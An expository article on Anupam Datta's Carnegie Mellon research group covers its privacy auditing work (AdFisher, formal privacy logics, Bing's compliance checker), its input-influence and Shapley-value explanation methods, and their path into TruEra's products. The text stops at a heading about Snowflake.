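# Anupam Datta's students and collaborators at Carnegie Mellon, and where their work went

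## The group's members and its early work on privacy and auditing

Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who taught at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) from 2007 to 2022, directed the Accountable Systems Lab, a research group there. Companies and public bodies use software to pick advertisements, approve loans and route medical records, and the people affected usually cannot check how that software treats them. The lab's members wanted such systems "to be accountable for their behavior", especially where privacy, fairness and security were at stake. They built methods for finding out whether a system breaks a rule, and later for explaining why it reached a particular decision.

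Some of this work eventually moved from the university to the start-up TruEra, which Datta co-founded and the data company Snowflake later acquired, and to the security company Gray Swan. The earliest work was on privacy and began before machine-learning explanations were much of a field.

The lab's member list dates from 2018 or later, since it includes a doctorate from that year, but it is old enough that its job titles may be out of date. It omits professors who worked with the group but did not belong to it, including Matt Fredrikson. He was a CMU assistant professor of computer science when *Researchers Consider Ways To Add Fairness in Automated Systems* (Palepu, 2017) described a $3 million project that Datta led for the National Science Foundation.

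| Role | People and dates |
|---|---|
| Director | Anupam Datta (at CMU 2007–2022) |
| Doctoral students, with year of PhD | Jason Franklin (2012), Michael Carl Tschantz (2012), Jeremiah Blocki (2014), Arunesh Sinha (2014), Divya Sharma (2015), Amit Datta (2018) |
| Doctoral students at the time of the list | Gihyuk Ko, Sophia Kovaleva, Caleb Lu, Shayak Sen |
| Postdocs | Dilsun Kaynar (2007–12), Deepak Garg (2009–11), Limin Jia (2009–11), Omar Chowdhury (2013–14) |
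| Postdocs at the time of the list | Arthur Azevedo de Amorim, Piotr Mardziel |
| Alumnus, role not given | Yair Zick |
| Faculty collaborators | Matt Fredrikson, CMU (2017 project); Helen Nissenbaum, New York University (2006 paper, 2017 project) |

Tschantz counts as both a student and an outside collaborator, because he kept working with Datta after his doctorate. Klas Leino and Zifan Wang, two CMU doctoral students who worked on neural networks, are not on the list, so it is unclear who advised them.

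### AdFisher: testing Google's ads from outside

In 2014, Google's Ad Settings page showed users what Google had inferred about their age, gender and interests, and let them edit it. For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Datta, Tschantz and Datta built a tool called AdFisher to find out whether the page showed everything that mattered and whether the edits had any effect.

The three researchers could not see Google's code, but they could control what a simulated user did on the web and record the ads that came back. This is called black-box access, which means controlling a system's inputs and seeing its outputs but not its inner workings. The system they studied included more than Google, because advertisers, websites and other users all affect which ad wins a given slot.

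Black-box access does not get you far if all you do is watch. Suppose women and men see different ads. Perhaps the ad system uses gender, or perhaps women and men visit different websites and the system uses that. To separate the two you need an intervention, meaning that you change one input on purpose, hold the others fixed, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the input has influence on the output, and one can go on to ask how much. (The group's 2016 measures, Quantitative Input Influence, start from the same move.)

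The best-known AdFisher experiment intervened on the gender setting. It went like this:

1. AdFisher opened ten fresh Firefox browsers on one machine, with no history and no cookies. Ten was as many as the researchers' hardware and network could run at once.
2. It split the ten at random into two halves and set the gender on the Ad Settings page to female for one half and male for the other. All ten then visited the top 100 employment websites in a public ranking, and afterwards collected the text ads that Google served on the *Times of India* site.
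3. It repeated this for 100 blocks of ten, so 1,000 browsers in all, over 45 hours. Ads change from hour to hour, so the analysis only ever compares browsers within the same block.
4. It trained a classifier on the ads of 900 browsers to guess each browser's gender setting. The classifier was a logistic regression: each ad gets a weight, the weights of the ads a browser received add up, and the sign of the total decides the guess.
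5. It tried the classifier on the 100 browsers it had held back.

Blind guessing would get about 50% right. The classifier got 93%.

To rule out luck, the researchers used a permutation test. If the gender setting has no effect, then "female" and "male" are arbitrary tags, and shuffling them within each block should usually give an accuracy about as good as the real one. AdFisher shuffled the tags a million times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the true tags:

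p = (shuffles with accuracy ≥ 93%) / (all shuffles)

Datta and colleagues reported a cautious upper bound of 0.0000053 on this share, the figure their method gives when none of a million shuffles matches the real result. Correcting for the five gender experiments they ran raises it to 0.0000265. The test suits advertising because it does not assume that the browsers are independent, which they surely were not, since they all drew on the same advertisers' budgets.

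The two ads that the classifier weighted most heavily as signs of a "male" browser came from one career-coaching service and promoted "$200k+" executive jobs. Google served them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The more common of the two reached 402 of the 500 male browsers and 60 of the 500 female ones.

The May result is about as clean as a result from outside a system can be, but it is narrow. The researchers ran three more versions in July 2014, two on the *Times of India* and one on the *Guardian*, and accuracy fell to between 55% and 57%, which was not significant. An earlier version in May, in which the browsers skipped the job sites, also found no significant effect. By July the coaching ads had almost vanished from the *Times of India*, falling from 2,170 showings to 48 in the matching run. All 48 went to male browsers, which fits the May pattern,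 but they reached only 15 of the 500. A test set would include only one or two of those browsers, too few to raise the classifier's accuracy much. The May finding therefore proves that the setting had a large effect on one advertiser's ads in one period, but it provides little evidence of how often such effects occurred.

The researchers also couldn't say who caused the gap. Datta described some possibilities in a later talk, *Accountability and Compliance in the Age of AI*. The coaching firm may have asked to target men, which Google allowed, or high earners, who are more often men. An algorithm optimizing for clicks could also have produced the same gap without anyone intending it. Who caused the gap matters legally in the United States, where the ban on job ads that express a preference by sex binds employers, unions and employment agencies. Datta proposed extending the ban to everyone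 involved in job advertising.

A less famous AdFisher experiment held up better. In it, 500 browsers visited the top 100 websites on substance abuse while another 500 sat idle. The first group then received ads for Watershed, a rehabilitation centre, more than 3,300 times, about 16% of all the ads it received, while the idle group received none. The Ad Settings page, which was meant to show users what Google had inferred about them, listed no interests for any of the 500 browsers that had visited the sites. Three variations in July also gave significant results, with Watershed at the top each time.

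The likely explanation is remarketing, in which a site pays to show ads to its past visitors on other sites; Watershed's site was among the 100. Datta and colleagues could not confirm this explanation from outside, but they noted that Google's rules forbade remarketing based on health information and considered the ads a breach.

Changing the settings page did affect the ads, though. Browsers that had dating removed from their listed interests received 34 ads with dating-related keywords, compared with 109 for the group that kept it. The corrected p-value was 0.0456, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

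In all 21 experiments, an intervention that changes the ads proves that an effect exists, but finding no change proves very little, because the effect may be too small to detect or may appear only for real users. An outside audit of this kind therefore can't rule out problems in a system.

### Privacy rules that a machine can check

An organisation that wants to audit itself is in a much better position because it has its own logs and source code. Datta had been working on that case for longer. That work started from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's philosophical theory of privacy. The theory, as *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) summarises it, holds that privacy is the appropriate flow of information and that each social setting has its own norms for what is appropriate. For example, it is unremarkable for one doctor to send a blood-test result to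 another, but sending the same result to the patient's employer breaks a norm.

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, expressed parts of this theory in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened and what must happen next. Their norms permit or forbid flows of information based on who the information is about, how it travels, and what the parties did before or must do afterwards. The language could express many of the privacy notions in the US laws HIPAA (health records), COPPA (children's data) and GLBA (financial data).

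*GoldCoin* (2024), which grounds large language models in HIPAA, still uses the notation. It describes a disclosure by the roles of sender, recipient and patient, the type of information and the purpose, then matches the disclosure to the legal clause that allows or forbids it.

According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), the 2006 work could automatically enforce only the simplest part of its language, which excludes phrases such as "for every patient and every message". Real privacy law consists largely of such phrases. Enforcement is also difficult because logs have gaps, and some legal conditions depend on human judgement that no log contains.

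Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, dealt with both problems by letting each fact in a log be true, false or unknown. One of their examples is a hospital rule that comes to this:

> If a message contains a patient's health information, either the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or the patient consented beforehand.

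Suppose the log shows that a hospital sent a patient's medication list to a Dr Lee, with the purpose marked "surgery". The algorithm first finds the messages to which the rule applies. This search ends because the log contains finitely many messages, although infinitely many are possible. The algorithm then marks as true that medications count as health information and that Lee is the patient's doctor. It leaves unknown whether this surgery counts as treatment, because a person must judge that. Consent is also unknown if the forms are still in another department.

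The algorithm then deletes everything it has settled and returns the remainder, which Garg and colleagues call the residual policy. Here it is "the surgery is treatment, or the patient consented". If the consent form turns up, the rule holds and no one has to decide whether the surgery is treatment. If neither condition is true, the hospital has violated the rule. If Lee had not been the patient's doctor, only the question of consent would have remained.

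In symbols, one round is reduce(L, φ) = φ′, where L is the log, φ the policy and φ′ the residue. The researchers proved that each round ends, that φ′ contains only conditions that cannot be decided from L, and that any later, fuller log satisfies φ exactly when it satisfies φ′. The last property lets an auditor discard φ and check later logs against φ′.

The HIPAA Privacy Rule has 84 clauses about passing on information. The researchers estimated that the algorithm could settle every basic condition in 17 of them and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. People would have more to do in the remaining 43, about half the total. The method also relies on the labels on each message, so a sender can evade the check by mislabeling a medical record. It is still a good way to reduce an auditor's workload. Commercial tools of the time flagged suspicious entries but did not help decide which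 were violations. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015), by Chowdhury, Garg and colleagues, extended the approach to encrypted logs, with a low to moderate loss of speed.

Jeremiah Blocki, who worked in the group at the same time, co-wrote with Datta, Garg and others a 2011 paper on formal privacy rules and audit mechanisms (listed in dblp under *Deepak Garg 0001*). He also worked on passwords and on differential privacy, a guarantee that a published result would be almost the same whether or not any one person's record was in the data. Datta's Carnegie Mellon faculty page lists social networks and password protection among the applications of the group's differential privacy results.

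### The compliance checker at Bing

The group's most industrial privacy work checks code instead of logs. Microsoft's privacy promises for its search engine, Bing, included keeping certain kinds of personal data apart and deleting others on schedule. Several thousand developers wrote the programs that had to comply with those promises. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (2014), by Sen, Guha and colleagues, describes the earlier way of checking compliance, in which any one step could take weeks: a privacy specialist learned in a meeting that a program used internet (IP) addresses and asked the team to cut off the last part of each address, and an auditor later asked whether the fix was still there.

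Their replacement has two parts. Legalease is a language in which a lawyer can write a rule as a ban with exceptions. "Full IP address will not be used for advertising" becomes:

```
DENY DataType IPAddress
     UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
     ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

Grok, the other part, maps which data flow into which programs. If a column of IP addresses feeds a program, the program gets the label "IPAddress", and so does whatever it feeds, unless a step truncates the address and changes the label. The checker then looks for advertising programs that carry the "IPAddress" label. In most programming languages such labels would soon spread to everything, but Bing's data-processing languages had no shared global state, which limited the spread.

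Getting the first labels was the hard part, because it was impractical to ask thousands of developers to annotate old code. Grok inferred labels from column names, which produced errors. A pattern for "email" matched columns of real addresses, but also a column called emailResponseRate, which held a number. One person spent a week on these patterns and ended up with about 2,500 exceptions. Sen and colleagues then asked 12 teams to verify about 18 points each, chosen so that the answers would propagate as far as possible through the map, and this gave reliable labels to 60% of it.

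A team of five got the system running, and it checked over a million distinct lines of code a day, about a fifth of which had changed since the day before. In a small trial, 12 Microsoft employees, most of them privacy specialists with little coding experience, read a one-page guide and translated nine policy clauses in about 14 minutes, mostly correctly. The researchers could not estimate how much the checker missed because they had no independent record of the right labels, and they conceded that a developer who deliberately misnamed columns might evade it.

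According to Carnegie Mellon University's 2014 press release *Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft Research Automate Privacy Compliance for Big Data Systems*, Microsoft Research had built Grok, and Bing had deployed it the year before, but writing policies for it was cumbersome. Legalease came out of Shayak Sen's internship at Microsoft and the collaboration that followed. The group's main contribution was thus the language that made an existing tool usable by lawyers.

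Datta also claims on his faculty page that Microsoft developed the work further in a project called DataMap, which became "a key foundation" of the company's toolkit for complying with the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, in its cloud and office products. This is plausible but rests on Datta's word, whereas the account of the Bing deployment is backed by Microsoft employees, who were four of the Bing paper's six authors.

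### Later research by Garg, Blocki, Tschantz and Amit Datta

Garg stayed closest to the original problem, at least for a while. He is tenured at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, where his group built Guardat, Thoth and Qapla between 2015 and 2017. These systems enforce data policies inside storage, search and databases as requests come in, whereas the CMU algorithm checked logs afterward. His recent papers are mostly about proving programs correct, including one on tree traversals listed by POPL 2026.

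Blocki has been an associate professor at Purdue University since August 2023. He works on making stolen passwords harder to crack by forcing attackers to use a lot of memory, and he has continued to work on differential privacy. dblp lists two of his papers on it from 2025, one about data compression and one about algorithms that read only part of their input.

Tschantz moved to the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, California, and was a senior researcher there in 2017, when he joined Datta and Fredrikson on the National Science Foundation project. Amit Datta went to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, after his 2018 doctorate. The records for both posts are years old, and either man may have moved since.

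## Measuring what influences a model's decision

AdFisher's experiments showed that a gender setting changed the ads Google served, but not how much gender mattered compared with everything else Google knew. The group's next project addressed how much an input matters, for auditors with much better access, such as a bank or regulator that can run a model on any inputs and has data on the people concerned. In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick proposed a family of measures called Quantitative Input Influence (QII) in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*.

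Their running example is a moving company that uses software to screen job applicants. The software receives each applicant's gender and lifting ability. Men can lift more on average, so the software could approve fewer women by relying on either input. The difference matters legally because a US employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity. Suppose the software approves 20% of women. An analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value, and the approval rate stays at 20%. The analyst then randomizes lifting ability instead, and the rate rises. This shows that the software uses lifting ability and not gender.

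### From one input to the Shapley value

The general definition is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

where X is the real data and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same data with input i replaced by an independent random draw from the values that input takes in the population. Q is the quantity of interest, the feature of the model's behaviour that the analyst wants to explain. It can be the share of women approved, the gap in approval rates between two groups, or the chance that one applicant keeps the decision they got.

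Changing inputs singly often turns up nothing. Datta and colleagues checked 19,537 people in census data, and for more than half of them no single input had any influence on the model's decision. They therefore also defined the influence of a set of inputs S, which the analyst replaces together with values drawn jointly from the population:

ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ)

The marginal influence of input i is the influence it adds to that of a set S of inputs already replaced, ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S). This amount depends on S, so the last step is to average it over every order in which one could replace the inputs. That average is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members.

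In a simple example, a classifier returns yes only for people who are old and have a high income. Half the population is old and half has a high income, independently. A young person with a low income gets a no. Q is the probability that the result stays no when some of this person's inputs are replaced with random draws from the population. Replacing only age or only income leaves Q at 1, because the other input still rules out a yes. Replacing both lowers Q to 3/4, because a quarter of the draws produce an old person with a high income.

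| Order of replacement | Credit to age | Credit to income |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then income | 0 | 1/4 |
| Income, then age | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Scores can be negative. An old person with a low income is also refused, and the same arithmetic gives income a score of 3/8 and age a score of −1/8. Income explains the refusal, and age scores below zero because being old made refusal less likely.

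### The census experiments

The main test used US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Datta and colleagues trained each of four kinds of model twice, once with gender among the inputs and once without. Removing gender from the logistic regression took gender's QII from 0.036 to 0, which was inevitable because a model can't respond to an input it never receives. But the gap in outcomes between the sexes rose slightly, from 0.286 to 0.295, and in the decision tree it widened from 0.302 to 0.377. Ordinary correlation also hardly changed, so an auditor who looked only at associations could not have told the two logistic models apart.

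To find the source of a gap in predictions between groups, one can measure how much each input contributes to it. In a model that received gender as an input, marital status contributed more to the gap between the sexes than gender did. In a second dataset, a survey of young Americans used to predict arrests, drug history correlated with race, but randomizing it would have widened the racial gap in predictions. Deleting every input that correlates with race can therefore make outcomes less equal.

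The researchers produced transparency reports, which rank the factors that influenced a single decision. One covers "Mr. X", a 23-year-old from Vietnam who works in craft and repair, left school in the 11th grade and has never married. The model put him in the low-income class even though he reported $14,344 in capital gains, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. His report puts marital status, relationship (his position in the household) and education at the top, rather than ethnicity or country of origin, which he might well have suspected. A report can also show that a model relied on such traits. The top factors for "Mr. Z", whom the arrest model flagged although he had no history of drug use or smoking, were race, birth year and gender.

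Deleting gender left the census gap in place because other inputs can stand in for it, and two papers from 2017 looked for such proxies inside a model's code. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that lends to people in mostly white zip codes and also, as cover, to people elsewhere who show little interest in a loan. Approvals then have no association with race, but one step of the calculation still predicts race and affects the result. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses those two conditions to define proxy use, which occurs when an intermediate step has an association of at least ε with the protected attribute and an influence of at least δ on the output. The researchers withheld marital status from a census income model and found a step based on relationship status that was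 effectively equivalent. When they dropped relationship status and retrained, a weaker proxy appeared, built from age, sex and capital losses. Their repair algorithm replaced that step and left most of the decision tree unchanged. People still have to judge which proxies are objectionable. Study time, for instance, was a proxy for students' drinking, but it is an obviously fair input for predicting grades. The method also requires full access to the model, and it can miss a proxy spread across many weak terms.

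### Objections to random replacement and to Shapley values

Mr. X's report also illustrates the most common complaint about QII, that random replacement creates impossible people. His record gives his relationship as "own child", and some random draws will turn him into a husband who has never married. Nothing in the training data determined how the model should treat such a person, but its output still counts toward the score. Marital status and relationship are two of the three inputs at the top of his report.

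In *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, Lu and Datta (2022) compare two ways to fill in a removed input. One uses values that fit the person's other attributes, which respects the correlations in the data, and they describe this as explaining the data. They choose the other, which ignores those correlations, because they describe it as explaining the model. In the moving company example, if the analyst fills in a missing lifting ability with values typical of the applicant's gender, gender appears to influence decisions that the software makes without it. For an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses gender, that error is worse than a few unrealistic hypothetical applicants. Mr. X has more reason to complain about those applicants, because his report doesn't show how much of each score comes from people who could not exist.

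The usual justification for averaging in Shapley's way is a proof that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms.

- **Symmetry:** inputs that always have the same effect get the same score.
- **Dummy:** an input that never has an effect gets zero.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the influence of all the inputs together.
- **Additivity:** if one adds two games together, each player's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

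Additivity is reasonable for money, but Datta and colleagues wrote that it "makes little intuitive sense" for explanations. They relied instead on a later proof by the game theorist H. P. Young, which derives the same formula after replacing the dummy and additivity axioms with monotonicity: if an input adds at least as much in one setting as in another, whatever else has been replaced, its score must be at least as high. The assumption that every set of replacements belongs in the average remains. The researchers conceded that the Shapley value doesn't account for which interventions are possible or desirable; for example, an applicant who wants to reverse a refusal can't change their age.

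Averaging also discards information that such an applicant would want. In the example of age and income, each input scores 1/8, but changing either one alone has no effect. The scores would be the same for a model in which replacing either input alone flipped the decision an eighth of the time and replacing both flipped it a quarter of the time. The set influences do distinguish the two models, because each input alone has an influence of 0 in the first and 1/8 in the second, although the pair has an influence of 1/4 in both. A report could list the set influences for a handful of inputs, but hardly for the 13 in Mr. X's record, which form 8,191 sets.

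Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation because there are so many sets, so in practice people estimate them from samples. In 2016 this took between 7 and 10 seconds for three of the four kinds of model and 42 minutes for the fourth, a kernel support vector machine. KernelSHAP, the most widely used estimator, was in use for years before Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) proved, in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, what they believe are its first error guarantees. The guarantees are a reason to trust its estimates of Shapley values more, but they have no bearing on whether Shapley values are the right thing to estimate.

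### Looking inside an image classifier

QII suits inputs that mean something by themselves, such as age or income, but a single pixel means almost nothing. The 2016 paper left images to future work. Leino, Sen and colleagues measured the influence of units inside a neural network instead of its inputs in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). Some of these units respond to recognizable things such as wheels.

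They cut the network in two at a chosen layer. The first part, h, turns an image x into the activations z of that layer's units. The second part, g, turns those activations into the quantity of interest. The influence of unit j is

χⱼ = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ at z = h(x)) P(x) dx

A unit's influence is how fast the quantity changes as the unit's activation changes, averaged over a chosen distribution of images P. The result explains one decision if P is a single image, and what the network has learned about pelicans in general if P is all the pictures of pelicans. The quantity can also be a comparison. When the researchers used the network's score for "sports car" minus its score for "convertible", the most influential unit corresponded to the part of the picture showing the car's roof.

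For the main test, they used a 4,096-unit layer of VGG16, a standard image classifier. For a given class, they kept the units with the strongest positive and negative influence and set the others to zero. They then measured recall, the share of that class's pictures that the network still recognized.

| Class | Whole network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
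| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Precision was 1.0 throughout, so none of these gains came with false positives. The results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried many combinations of how many units to keep and reported the one with the best recall. But they also reported the best result for the activation method, so the comparison between the last two columns is reasonably fair. Evidently, a unit can be very active without contributing much to the answer.

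This measure avoids impossible inputs such as the never-married husband, because it takes gradients only at activations that images from the chosen distribution produce. Leino and colleagues made this restriction an axiom, arguing that a network's behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable. Sen and Datta co-wrote both papers, so the group had in effect accepted the main objection to its own earlier method. However, a gradient measures only the effect of a very small change. If a unit's effect has levelled off, its gradient is near zero even when switching the unit off would change the answer.

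Dhamdhere and colleagues, who proposed a rival measure called conductance in 2018, objected that such scores don't add up to the total change in the output. Leino and colleagues replied that they don't need to, because the scores measure how sensitive the output is to a unit, not the unit's share of a total. They added that even in game theory, some respectable measures of voting power lack this property. I think that reply works for ranking units, which is all the VGG16 test required, but a user who wants to know what fraction of a decision came from one unit needs a different measure.

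### Influence paths through BERT

Kaiji (Caleb) Lu, a doctoral student of Datta's, applied the same idea to language. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020), Lu, Wang and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT keeps a list of numbers for each word and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other words, while a skip connection copies the word's own numbers forward. Many researchers had treated the attention weights, which set how much each head draws from each word, as showing where information goes.

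Lu and colleagues gave BERT sentences with the verb blanked out. In some, a plural noun stood between a singular subject and its verb, or the reverse. They measured the score for the correct verb form minus the score for the wrong one (such as "is" against "are"). They calculated the influence along a path from a word to the blank by multiplying the gradients at each step, following the chain rule. In an earlier study of a smaller type of network, Lu had ranked all the paths. BERT has at least 10¹¹ paths per sentence, so the new method searches greedily, picking the position in the first layer that carries the most influence, then the best one in the next layer, and so on. It then finds, for each step, whether the influence passed mainly through the skip connection or through one of the attention heads.

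Skip connections made up 75.4% of those choices. Much of the information about whether a subject is singular or plural stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where one attention head moved it to the blank, so most of its path can't be seen in the attention weights.

To check this, the researchers zeroed everything outside the paths they had found. On one type of sentence, BERT still chose the right verb 96% of the time, the same as the intact model. Accuracy was 93% with paths chosen by conductance and 61% with paths chosen by attention weight. In a finer version that also removed individual heads, accuracy fell to 70%, and replacing each skip connection with all the heads in its layer lowered it to 50%, no better than guessing.

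This test somewhat favors the cut-down model, because it keeps the paths of words that push toward the correct answer and so discards much of the evidence for the wrong one. That probably explains why, on sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", the cut-down model scored 98% and the intact one 83%. The 75.4% figure also depends on the search choosing a single route per step, so it can choose one skip connection even when several heads each carry a little of the information. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this limit. The finding that attention weights alone are a poor guide to what influences the model is more reliable than the exact percentage.

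### Lu's work on word order

Lu's CV also lists research on gender bias in language models, three summer internships at TruEra and work on TruLens, a software library for explaining neural networks. It lists nothing after Lu's doctorate, which ended in May 2022. Lu's last project with Datta produced some of the best evidence that standard Shapley values can mislead.

Lu and Datta trained three networks on sequences of eight symbols, each with a different rule. The first had to output yes if the sequence began with a repeated symbol, the second if any two neighbours matched, and the third if any symbol occurred twice. All three correctly output yes for 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7. In each case, standard Shapley values give the first two symbols equal credit and the rest none, so they don't distinguish the three rules. Lu and Datta therefore treated each symbol's position as an extra input, which they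 "removed" by shuffling. Position then received credit in the first two networks and none in the third, whose rule does not depend on order.

They next studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It tended to accept that "The doctors visited the lawyers" implies "The lawyers visited the doctors", because the words are the same. Other researchers had retrained it in two ways. One added sentences with their parts swapped to the training data, and the other focused on examples that a model ignoring word order could not learn. Both improved accuracy on such pairs, and standard Shapley values showed no difference between the two retrained models on sentences like the doctors-and-lawyers example. The order-sensitive values suggested that only the second model had learned to use order, while the first had just become less likely to accept sentences that shared words.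 If so, the first should do worse when the two sentences are identical and the answer is plainly yes. Few explanation methods are tested this directly, by predicting a failure that nobody has yet looked for. The first model got 64% of the identical pairs right, compared with 94% for the second and 100% for the original.

The same paper raises doubts about the influence scores in the BERT study. On the symbol sequences, where the right explanation is known, Lu and Datta also tried integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a neutral starting point to the real input. The resulting scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the truth and varied widely between runs, whereas both kinds of Shapley value reached 0.99. The BERT study's influence patterns use the same kind of average, with a blank as the starting point. The experiments that removed parts of BERT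 therefore support the study's main result better than the influence scores do.

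## From influence measures to commercial evaluation tools

KernelSHAP, the estimator that went years without error guarantees, is part of SHAP, a widely used explanation method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published the year after QII. Both methods compute Shapley values, but there is little evidence that QII contributed to SHAP's success. There is much better evidence that QII reached industry through Datta and Sen, who started a company that sold it.

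### What SHAP took from earlier methods

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) lists QII as one of three earlier methods that used Shapley values to explain predictions. Another, Shapley regression values, retrains the model on every possible subset of the inputs, which is infeasible when there are many inputs. The third, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Shapley sampling values, avoids retraining by filling in removed inputs from the training data, and averages over a sample of subsets instead of all of them. Lundberg and Lee call QII's estimate "nearly identical" to the Shapley sampling estimate and note that Datta's group proposed it independently.

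SHAP kept the sampling estimate as one option and added two larger things. The first was a theorem. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including the popular LIME, all explain a prediction with the same kind of sum:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ

where z′ᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is missing, and φᵢ is the credit that input i receives. They proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the credits add up to the prediction, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. The last condition is close to Young's monotonicity, which Datta and colleagues had used to justify QII, and Lundberg and Lee cite Young's proof too.

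The second addition was KernelSHAP. It switches inputs on and off in many combinations, records the model's output each time, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the Shapley values. A combination with k of the M inputs present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of such combinations. With four inputs, combinations with one or three present get a weight of 1/4 and those with two get 1/8. The sampling methods estimate each input's credit separately, whereas here every run of the model helps to estimate all the credits, so KernelSHAP needs fewer runs for similar accuracy.

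SHAP is also narrower than QII. It explains one prediction at a time, while QII's quantity of interest could be the gap in approval rates between men and women.

In theory, SHAP and QII also differ in how they handle missing inputs. SHAP defines the output without an input as the model's average output among people who share the known inputs. Lu and Datta later described this approach as explaining the data instead of the model. But this average is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee's estimators can assume that the inputs are independent. They then replace missing inputs at random, as QII does, which can produce combinations of inputs that no real person could have.

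Lundberg and Lee knew QII and related their method to it, but they could have taken the same sampling estimate from Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and KernelSHAP was developed from LIME. Datta and Sen's company, TruEra, later advertised in *Limiting yourself to OSS SHAP for ML Observability?* that its founders' method "predates" SHAP. That is true, but it does not show that QII caused anyone to adopt SHAP.

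### TruEra and its customers

Datta and Sen founded TruEra, first called AILens, in early 2019 with Will Uppington, who had been on the founding team of the software company Bloomreach. TruEra traced its origins to 2014, when the Carnegie Mellon researchers found gender bias in online ads but had no tools to explain what caused it. Uppington had seen a similar problem in business, where managers asked why a model had made an odd prediction and the data scientists couldn't tell them. Piotr Mardziel, a former postdoc at Carnegie Mellon, joined TruEra's research team.

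According to *Choosing an Influence Algorithm* in TruEra's manual, customers could calculate influences with open-source SHAP or with QII, which was by then a proprietary package that required a licence. The software used QII by default when it was installed. The manual is the most direct evidence that the 2016 research became a commercial product.

TruEra's *Understanding Quantitative Input Influence (QII)* explains the scores using the example of Jane, whose loan application a model rejects. Her scores add up to the model's output for her minus its average output for a comparison group. Suppose the model gives Jane a 30% chance of repaying and the group averages 70%. Her scores must then total −40 points, for example −25 for debt, −20 for income and +5 for age. If everyone in the group had debts like hers, the debt score would be much closer to zero. TruEra wrote that QII accounts carefully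 for correlated inputs, but explained on the same page that the method breaks those correlations. Jane could therefore make the same complaint as Mr. X, that her scores rely on people who could not exist.

TruEra also published a benchmark of QII against SHAP, using a boosted-tree model and data from the credit-scoring company FICO. These results are for explaining predicted probabilities with a comparison group of 5,000 people. The error is the total distance between one person's scores and the reference values.

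| Method | Seconds per person | Error |
|---|---|---|
| TruEra, for any model | 0.065 | 0.016 |
| KernelSHAP | 21.8 | 0.020 |
| TruEra, for tree models | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| TreeSHAP (SHAP's version for tree models) | 0.004 | 0.077 |

KernelSHAP is slow here because it tests each sampled combination of inputs against every member of the comparison group. With a group of 500 it took 2.4 seconds, and with a single person it was slightly faster than TruEra's method. The accuracy figures call for more caution because the reference values came from TruEra's own tree algorithm, run with three million samples, and because TreeSHAP automatically cut the comparison group to 100 people, which accounts for some of its error. The speed advantage over KernelSHAP on large groups is convincing, but the benchmark covers only one model, which the company chose.

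TruEra eventually built an add-on, TruSHAP, for users of the popular rival tool SHAP. Data scientists could keep their SHAP code, change one import line, add a few settings, and see the results in TruEra's dashboards. The company demonstrated it with a model that predicted who survived the *Titanic*. A second-class ticket greatly raised the predicted chance of survival for women but barely changed it for men, a difference that a single importance score for ticket class would hide.

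The evidence on customers comes mostly from the company. insideHPC's *Truera Launches Model Intelligence Platform to Solve Machine Learning’s Black Box Problem* (2020) repeats TruEra's claim of early Fortune 100 customers in banking and insurance but names none, and reports a first funding round of $5.1 million. The bank Standard Chartered publicly described a trial in *Partnering with Truera to tackle unjust bias in AI assisted decision making* (2020). TruEra's software analysed one of the bank's "challenger" credit models, a candidate to replace a model in use. It identified the variables that drove risk scores and could search for harmless-looking variables that correlate with race or gender. This search is recognizably based on the group's work on proxies, although the 2017 definition also required a proxy to influence the output. The bank planned to extend the work but gave no results,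 so it is unclear whether the trial found a proxy or changed any lending decisions.

### What Snowflake kept

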